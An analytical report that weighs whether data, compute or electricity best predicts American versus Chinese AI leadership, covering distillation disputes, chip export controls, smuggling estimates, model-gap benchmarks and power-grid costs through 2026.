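Since about 2023, AI companies have wanted data that ordinary users do not produce. American firms such as Mercor and Scale AI recruit mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs, according to *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis by Pierson and Wang. The supply of such data depends much more on money and skilled people than on population.

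Labs also train models on data that models produce. Some of it is synthetic text, which one model writes for another to learn from. Some comes from reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with an automatic check, such as programming problems whose solutions must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method on mathematics and programming problems to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. The method needs a lot of computing power and people who can write good tasks, which is close to what Sheehan suggested in 2019. It works best where a program can check the answer, which is one reason labs still pay lawyers for training data.

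China's government has responded by trying to increase the supply. By June 2025, China had more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets totalling over 400 petabytes, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). That is about four million times what Kaplan and colleagues used, so the total is a poor guide to how useful the data is. A national plan published in 2026 calls for better datasets in more than two dozen fields by the end of 2028, and for a shift from cheap labelling to annotation by experts. In 2017, Paul Triolo of Eurasia Group had called China's data advantage insurmountable. Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the same firm, later told Pierson and Wang that Chinese labs struggle to find enough useful data because companies and government departments keep their data separate.

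China's privacy law became stricter than the argument assumed. Lee himself expected China to adopt a weaker version of Europe's data protection law, and the country's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar* reports that Chinese health data and court records are largely closed to AI developers. Tencent and ByteDance can train on data from their own social networks, which start-ups cannot use.

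Copyright has raised costs in both the United States and China. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In China, Huaxia Publishing House has printed a ban on AI training in one of its books. But a permissive law is not enough to produce a lead. Japan has allowed most training on copyrighted works since 2019, and none of the leading language models is Japanese.

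### Learning from a rival's model

A company can also get data from a competitor's product. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, under 1% of a large collection of web text, so the amount of data was evidently not the attraction.

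In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* reported (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September several US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, and OpenAI made one against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless and said that developers everywhere use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

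The accusers are competitors or a rival government, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that their disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. ByteDance's experience suggests that distillation helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

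Distillation weakens any forecast based on data, including one that favours America's expert-written data, because rivals can learn part of what a lab paid for from its models' answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that distillation could undercut American restrictions on selling chips to China. Chipmaking experience crossed borders in much the same way. But a lab that learns mainly from a rival's answers needs that rival to keep releasing better models, so distillation is probably more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

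### Factory and robot data

The newest version of the claim is that China will lead in robotics because its factories will supply the data that robots need to learn. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, 54% of the world total. This version avoids the main weakness of the old one, because there is no free archive of robot movements comparable to Common Crawl. China's 2026 dataset plan covers manufacturing, self-driving cars and "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. A separate draft plan, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes industrial datasets as a foundation for using AI throughout industry. These plans show officials' goals but don't establish what the data can do.

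Evidence from robots supports only part of the claim. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported in 2024 that robots handled unfamiliar objects and places better as training data grew, roughly following a power law. The gain came from the number of different objects and places, while extra demonstrations with the same object soon stopped helping. This weakens the version of the claim based on factory data, since a welding robot repeats the same programmed movement thousands of times a day.

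Companies that want varied data have mostly collected it on purpose, which companies in any country can do. Generalist AI, an American start-up, said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, and that error fell as a power law as the amount of data grew. The Chinese company AgiBot recorded about a million robot movements and published them, so its foreign competitors can use them.

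Factory data is more likely to help with tasks in the factory it came from. Ding cites cameras that learn to spot defects in knives. He said leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with 0.2–0.3% for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland, so they had a lot to gain. Such uses would help China to use AI widely, whether or not it had the best robots.

Among physical technologies, Lee's early forecasts look best for self-driving cars. In 2017 he and Triolo put Chinese companies two years behind American ones and expected them to at least share the lead eventually. By late 2025 Waymo and Baidu were each providing at least 250,000 driverless rides a week. Each got there with data it collected on the roads of the cities that let it operate, not with data from phones.

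## The claim that the country with the most computing power will lead, 2018 to 2026

The argument from computing power, or compute, has held up better than the argument from data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and American companies have made the best models throughout. But the best Chinese models are only about six months behind, a smaller gap than a sevenfold difference in compute would suggest. Compute has been a better guide to which countries have leading AI companies at all, and how many users those companies can serve, than to the gap between their models.

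The argument became common after 2018, when OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In a 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic called American dominance in AI "contingent on America's continued compute advantage". Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from policies that keep chips away from them, but the technical part of its claim rests on a carefully measured relationship between compute and model performance.

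### What more compute buys

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it reads text one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

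In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the training took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

Kaplan and colleagues, whose results on data appear in the previous section, also measured how the loss falls as compute grows. If a lab chooses the best size of model for its budget, then roughly:

loss = a × (training compute)^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. A lab with 7.2 times as much compute as its rival, as the United States has over China, would have a loss about 9% lower. That is a real advantage, but the lab would have to multiply its compute by 7.2 again to lower the loss by another 9%.

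Labs also use compute for experiments. Researchers test many ideas on small models before committing to a large training run, and a lab with more chips can test more ideas at once. The formula leaves this out because it describes a single run with a method the lab already has.

Serving users also takes compute, because the model does new calculations for every answer, and this need can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%.

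### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. A country's share depends on whether they count the chips inside its borders, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use.

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | About 72% in the United States and 10% in China, since 2022 |
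| Who owns them? | Five American companies owned 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Who uses them? | The five best-supplied AI developers, all American, probably used under half at the end of 2025 |

The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI finds that their combined share has risen from 63% in early 2024. The 71% and 72% figures are close by coincidence, since these companies also have data centres abroad and other owners have chips in America.

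Most leading AI developers rent their chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. Google owned about a quarter of all the AI compute ever sold, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and its DeepMind lab probably got less than half. Much of the rest of the world's compute ran smaller models, or systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

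China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This figure combines two estimates from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026): about 1.2 million that China imported legally or made itself, and about 660,000 that smugglers brought in. By these estimates, all the companies in China together had only slightly more compute than OpenAI.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Nobody knows how much they rent, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the bottom of that range would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by about a third, and the top would make it several times larger.

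### Why Japan, Germany and France hold little AI compute

Japan, Germany and France were strong in older kinds of supercomputing, and Japan's Fugaku was the fastest supercomputer in the world from 2020 to 2022. But Epoch AI found that by May 2025 all three played only a marginal role in AI computing. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters (large groups of linked chips), and China had 15%. Epoch AI attributes most of the change to the growing dominance of large technology companies, which are mostly American.

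Governments paid for most of the older supercomputers, which scientists used for problems such as forecasting the weather and simulating nuclear reactions. A government could lead the world by building one excellent machine every few years. AI companies need far more chips and replace them much faster, and they buy them with money from advertising, cloud services and investors.

Germany's JUPITER, which opened in 2025, is one of the fastest scientific computers in the world. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI had access to about 70 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

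Neither Japan nor any European country has an internet or cloud company on the scale of Google or Amazon. Such a company has the money to buy chips and enough uses for them to keep them running even if its own AI models fail. Skill at building supercomputers could not replace these complementary assets. Investment can still close part of the gap in France, where French and Emirati investors plan a campus with about 500,000 advanced chips, which they hope to open by 2028.

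Compute is harder than coal to treat as an independent cause of a country's lead. Britain had its coal before anyone invented the steam engine, but countries get compute by buying it, and the biggest buyers are successful technology companies. America's large share of compute is therefore partly a result of its lead in technology as well as a cause of its lead in AI.

### How far behind Chinese models are

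Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, by finding when an American model first matched the score of today's best Chinese model. Scores jump when new models are released, so the result depends on which American model they choose. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, although a trend line can hide a sudden improvement.

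Some people thought they saw such an improvement in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at writing web pages and other front-end code. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, whose report said that China had caught up.

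British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking skills. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 real software flaws to exploit. The best models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

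The choice of tests matters as much for general ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April. V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but only about as well as OpenAI's eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's own selection. It scored 97% to the newer GPT-5.5's 100% in a school mathematics competition, but 44% to 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. Private tests are the better guide because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

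Percentage gaps in average scores can also be misleading. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reported a gap of about 3% in October 2026, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June. When both models get nearly full marks on the easy tests, the average hides how far apart they are on the hard ones. CAISI, whose method accounts for the difficulty of each task, estimates that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

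Other estimates come from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute. Some estimates compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models. The leading open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese.

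| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | 8 |
| UK institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
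| Barry | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, hacking skills | 6 to 7 |

A reasonable central estimate of the American lead over China in December 2026 is six months, and the evidence fits a range of four to eight. The gap may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. All these estimates cover only released models, so they would miss a larger lead in models that American labs keep for their own use.

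### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute

The two gaps are easier to compare if both are in months. If a leader's compute grows at a steady rate, a rival with less compute has what the leader had some time ago:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If America's stock grows at that rate, a country with 7.2 times less compute is about 22 months behind. The best Chinese models trail the best American models by much less than that.

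Better methods explain roughly two-thirds of the difference. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on nearly five times as much text, and it did better on most tests. Researchers estimated in 2024 that improvements of all kinds had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

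If an American lab triples its compute and gets 2.8 times as much from each unit every year, its effective compute grows about 8.5-fold annually. A Chinese lab that knows the same methods but has 7.2 times less compute would then be about 11 months behind, not the 22 months implied by growth in compute alone. This rough calculation shows why a large shortage of chips need not mean a long delay when methods improve quickly and spread.

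Methods do spread, as researchers publish many of them, move between companies and release models that others can take apart. Followers also need fewer experiments, because they know which ideas have worked and don't have to repeat every failure. Labs can save more work by learning from the answers of a rival's model, as the previous section describes.

### DeepSeek and its successors

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, showed how much computation a lab could save through model design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, splits part of the model into many specialised blocks and sends each token to a few of them. By the formula above, training V3 on its 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and it would have taken about 18 times as many if every token had used every parameter.

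DeepSeek said that training V3 took 2,788,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. That is about eight weeks on 2,048 chips, and at $2 per chip per hour it would cost $5.576 million. After the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, many people took the figure to mean that advanced AI no longer needed many chips. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek's rise wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares.

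Gregory Allen, an American policy analyst, testified to the House science committee that DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covered only the final, successful training run and not the hundreds of experiments before it. He also rejected the conclusion that labs could do without huge numbers of the best chips. Efficient methods do not remove the advantage of having more compute, because a lab with more chips can use the same methods to train a larger model. DeepSeek published much of what it did, so American labs could copy its methods.

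DeepSeek's later models are still cheap to use for their quality. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. On tasks that both solved, V4 Pro cost less in five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These costs are based on each company's list prices, which may include different profit margins, so they are only indirect evidence of efficiency.

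Other Chinese labs have caught up with DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost 40% less to use than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in one general comparison of text answers. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having so many labs makes China less dependent on any one lab's success, but they have to share its small stock of chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

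Chinese labs also have more compute than the official trade figures show. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute and about as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. First, it added up alleged smuggling cases from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated how many dealers in China were selling restricted chips and how many chips each sold. The median was about 530,000 by the first method and 700,000 by the second. Epoch AI's central assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected is largely a guess.

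The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had used a similar method to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggled chips help Chinese labs keep up, but they cannot explain the whole difference. Without them, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.9 million. By the formula above, with an effective growth rate of 8.5 times a year, having a third less compute would set China back only another two or three months. Rented chips could matter more, but the estimates are too uncertain to say how much.

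### What compute does predict

Compute predicts fairly well which countries have companies at the frontier. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, and the nearest challengers came mostly from China. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that these two countries account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Countries with excellent researchers but few chips, such as France, Canada and Japan, have not led. This cannot be attributed to compute alone, because they also lack America's large technology companies and investors.

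Compute is also a good predictor of how many people a company can serve. Algorithms spread between countries, but each chip can process only a limited number of queries an hour. In a review of Chinese language models, gleech described the labs as severely short of compute and reported that they compress their models heavily to save it, storing each parameter less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 32. The compressed model needs less memory and runs faster, but it can lose some accuracy.

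Chinese companies also process many users' requests together, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. This gets more work out of each chip but makes individual users wait longer. Such methods are common in America too, so their use alone does not prove a shortage. Chinese labs still seek out Nvidia chips despite their government's pressure to buy Chinese ones, which strengthens the evidence of a shortage.

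A shortage of computing capacity is also one reason Chinese labs earn less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together have about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other reasons include lower prices and open-weight models, which other companies can run without paying the developer. Of the four senses of "lead", America's compute has so far predicted most clearly who would produce and earn the most, and less clearly how far ahead its best models would be.

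### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has tried to increase its advantage by restricting what China can buy. These restrictions are a useful test of the argument because they change China's access to compute without directly changing its researchers or data.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the limits to chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 rules |
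| December 2024 | It restricts sales of the high-speed memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | It announces worldwide licensing with limits on most countries, a plan it drops in May |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, another reduced Nvidia chip, but allows sales again from July |
| December 2025 | It announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China |

US export controls on chips have had many gaps. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before October 2022, equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. Nearly all of China's compute at the end of 2025 must therefore have arrived or been made there after the controls began. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so V3's success is weak evidence about the effect of the stricter later rules.

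American officials disagree about how strict chip export rules should be. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs: Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes the January 2025 plan as an attempt to control the location of advanced chips worldwide. By the end of that year, the government was loosening the rules for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that sellers must certify that exports to China will not leave American customers with fewer chips. Some members of Congress want tighter rules, including limits on renting American chips from abroad.

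### The evidence that the controls work

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, its output would equal about 23 million H100s, the chip it began shipping in 2022, while Huawei's would equal about 880,000. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of the H100.

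American controls cause much of this difference. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC will fit about 224 million in Nvidia's next chips.

Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks abroad before the controls of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips that year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of its output will use slower memory, which suits some parts of running a model but not others. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its compute output could stay at around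 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Software adds to the problem. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness is a reason for the United States to keep its controls. If China could make enough good chips for itself, American restrictions would achieve little.

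### The evidence that the controls speed up substitution

Critics reply that export controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American technology. They say the controls also guarantee customers for Chinese chips that few would otherwise choose. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 14 times as much.

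Customers can also help improve a product. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI labs used it for demanding work and reported what went wrong. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei, since export controls push them to do more of their work on Huawei's chips. A shortage of chips also encourages labs to find ways to use less compute, just as expensive coal encouraged Cornish engineers to use less fuel.

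But China might have tried to replace American chips even without the controls. The Institute for Progress reports that in 2025, after Washington had allowed sales of the H20, Chinese regulators barred purchases of it, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. The institute therefore expects American sales to do little to slow Huawei. That argument is persuasive about selling more chips now, but less so about what would have happened without the controls, because Chinese officials had less reason to worry about depending on Nvidia before Washington showed that it could cut them off.

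China's domestic chip production has so far grown much too slowly to replace the chips it cannot buy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, the computing that Nvidia's chips do with each unit of memory will rise from about 2.7 times that of Huawei's chips to about nine times. Even with its worst shortage, memory, partly eased, Huawei would still produce only about a hundredth of Nvidia's compute in 2028.

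Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its expected output in 2026, but only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to start stacking layers of processing circuits in 2030, which would let it fit more transistors into a chip without better lithography machines. If that works, the case that export controls speed up China's replacement of foreign chips with its own will be stronger in the 2030s than it is now.

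## The claim that the country with the most electricity will lead, 2024 to 2026

China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, and it has power to spare in the regions where it is building data centres. This has helped Chinese AI much less than supporters of the claim suggest, because Chinese companies run short of chips long before they run short of power. American companies do run short of power, but a late grid connection costs them far more than expensive electricity does, so they buy gas turbines, move to another state or build abroad. The claim is mostly a forecast about the years up to 2030, and it could still come true if China gets many more chips.

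### The electron gap

OpenAI did the most to popularise the claim. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) compares the 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with the 1,251 GW that the United States had in total. America added 51 GW that year. "Electrons are the new oil," OpenAI wrote. OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that the 100 GW a year it wanted America to build would also cover ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old power stations.

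Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because energy is cheaper there. He soon softened this to say that China was just behind. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* quotes him as saying that China can "build a hospital in a weekend" while an American data centre takes three years. Huang was also trying to persuade Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips to China, partly by arguing that the race was close.

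Chinese officials make a similar argument. Huang Zhiqiang, a senior official in Inner Mongolia, told China Daily that the demand for computing power "is underpinned by electricity". He wants his region, which has long exported coal and power, to use its wind and solar energy for computing instead. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI centres in 2025, reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025).

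### How large the gap is

Yew and Wen report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, compared with about 4.4 trillion in the United States. China added 543 GW of generating capacity that year and plans to add another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, which is more than the European Union's total capacity.

Capacity figures exaggerate the gap because most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind. In a year, a solar panel in China produces about as much as it would in 1,200 hours at full power, roughly a seventh of its theoretical maximum. A data centre runs day and night, so a gigawatt of new solar panels can supply only about 140 megawatts (MW) of steady demand, with batteries or other power stations needed when the sun isn't strong enough.

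Total generation is also a poor measure of the power a new data centre can get, since factories and homes already use most of it. Spare capacity is a better measure. Goldman Sachs forecast in late 2025 that China would have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, more than three times what it expected all the world's data centres to need. Some regions already have a surplus. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that China's largest groups of data centres are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, two of the regions where grid operators most often tell wind and solar farms to switch off because nobody can use their power.

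*Why American data centers can't plug in*, published by Works in Progress, argues that the United States has enough energy but cannot connect new data centres to it fast enough. The International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years to build, and that waits for key grid components have doubled in three years. The Institute for Progress describes ten-year delays in permitting new lines and connecting new power stations. American electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, so utilities were out of practice at expanding. Anthropic also blames slow and inconsistent regulation.

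Prices reflect the strain on the US power grid. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. That payment rose by more than 800% in one year, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *America has the chips. Here’s what it’s missing in race with China*.

### What cheap electricity saves

The cost-share rule from the first section shows how much a lower price is worth. Take computing hardware that costs $40,000, draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW) and runs for four years:

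1.4 kW × 8,760 hours × 4 years ≈ 49,000 kWh

At 8 cents per kWh, the electricity costs about $3,900. In a country where electricity costs half as much, the owner saves about $1,960, or 5% of the hardware's price.

Electricity is also a small share of the cost of a whole data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, has 1.1 GW of power capacity and can do as much computing as 700,000 H100 chips. If it ran at full power all year at 8.6 cents per kWh, the average price American industry paid in 2025, its electricity would cost about $830 million. If the $35 billion is spread over four years, at $8.75 billion a year, electricity is about 9% of the annual total, and halving its price would save a little over 4%. If the equipment lasted six years, the saving would be about 6%.

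Xie bases his forecast on electricity being the main cost of AI, probably because he is counting only operating expenses. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that a China Mobile data centre in Hohhot, the regional capital, paid about 290 million yuan (roughly $40 million) for electricity in 2025, over 70% of its operating expenses. Those expenses leave out the chips, which the company had already bought.

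Electricity's share of operating expenses matters in a glut, when owners who have already paid for their chips need only cover their running costs. If AI companies built far too many data centres and prices collapsed, those with the cheapest power could keep selling after others had shut theirs down. This would help them survive a price war, but they would make little profit.

### What a late connection costs

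Suppose the same $40,000 of hardware sits in a warehouse for a year because the building has no power. If newer chips will make it obsolete after four years anyway, the owner loses a quarter of its useful life, worth about $10,000. That is five times what halving the price of electricity would save over the four years.

For a site the size of New Carlisle, assume that customers would rent 80% of the available hours at $2 per H100-equivalent, the hourly rate that DeepSeek used to cost its own training run:

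700,000 × 8,760 hours × 80% × $2 ≈ $9.8 billion a year

A company with idle chips would lose about $9 billion from a year's delay, after subtracting what it saved on electricity. If its electricity price were halved, it would need 22 years to save that much. Paying an extra 23 cents per kWh for four years would be better for the company than waiting, although its electricity bill would almost quadruple.

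A company without power loses much less if it has not yet bought the chips, because it can order them later and may get a better model. It loses a year's profit and some ground to its rivals, but has no expensive equipment losing value. The worst position is to have the chips and no power, and this has happened. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he lacked finished buildings where he could plug in chips, and that the supply of chips was no longer his problem.

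### Whether power or chips are scarcer

American computing has grown extremely fast despite the delays Nadella described. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is currently Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, now the owner of Musk's xAI. It had no working chips in early September 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents by late October and 1.1 million by July 2026. America's biggest technology firms will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2% of GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which suggests they expect to have enough electricity to run the equipment they buy.

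AI chips nevertheless need enough power to cause trouble. Racks of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips draw about 0.75 kW per H100-equivalent, or 0.9 kW with a fifth added for cooling and other losses. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make roughly 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would need about 20 GW. If 72% of them went to the United States, it would need about 15 GW of steady new supply for a single year's chips. Power therefore limits many American projects, and it probably slows growth in the country's total computing capacity somewhat. The size of that effect is hard to measure because chip supply would still limit growth if every site had power.

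Epoch AI has become less worried about power. In April 2025 it expected companies to find the chips and money for ever larger systems but to run into power constraints by 2030, PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By December 2025 some Epoch AI researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, according to its *AI energy use*.

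The answer is much clearer for China, where a surplus of 400 GW is of little use because the country's own chips can take up only about 2 GW of it a year. Huawei is expected to make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, as the previous section noted. If they used power at the same rate as Huawei's data centre in Horinger, described below, they would need about 2.2 GW. China added that much generating capacity every day and a half in 2025. Even if all of it had been solar panels, which deliver only a seventh of their capacity, ten or eleven days of building would have been enough.

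### How American companies get around the grid

When the grid cannot supply a data centre in time, the most common solution is for the company to generate its own power beside it. When Tennessee could not supply Colossus 2 in time, xAI built a gigawatt-scale power plant across the state line in Mississippi, according to SemiAnalysis. Its survey of on-site generation covers turbines adapted from aircraft engines, heavier industrial turbines, piston engines that burn gas, and fuel cells. Small generators are less efficient than a large power station, but a company can install them in months.

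Companies accept the extra cost of a private power plant because leaving chips idle for a year would cost much more. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a 1 GW data centre at about $30 billion, including chips, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that a gas plant big enough to run it would cost about $3.5 billion. The plant therefore adds about 12% to the investment.

Another option is to use the grid more flexibly. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the existing American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those peaks. This cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. At the rents assumed above, it would reduce revenue at a site like New Carlisle by about $25 million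 a year.

Few companies have done this, despite the large potential gains. As Ostrovsky notes, they would already be doing it if it were easy. The chips in a large training run work in step, so cutting power to some of them can interrupt the rest. A utility also has to be confident that the data centre will switch off when the grid needs it to. Batteries can help, but they run down after a few hours.

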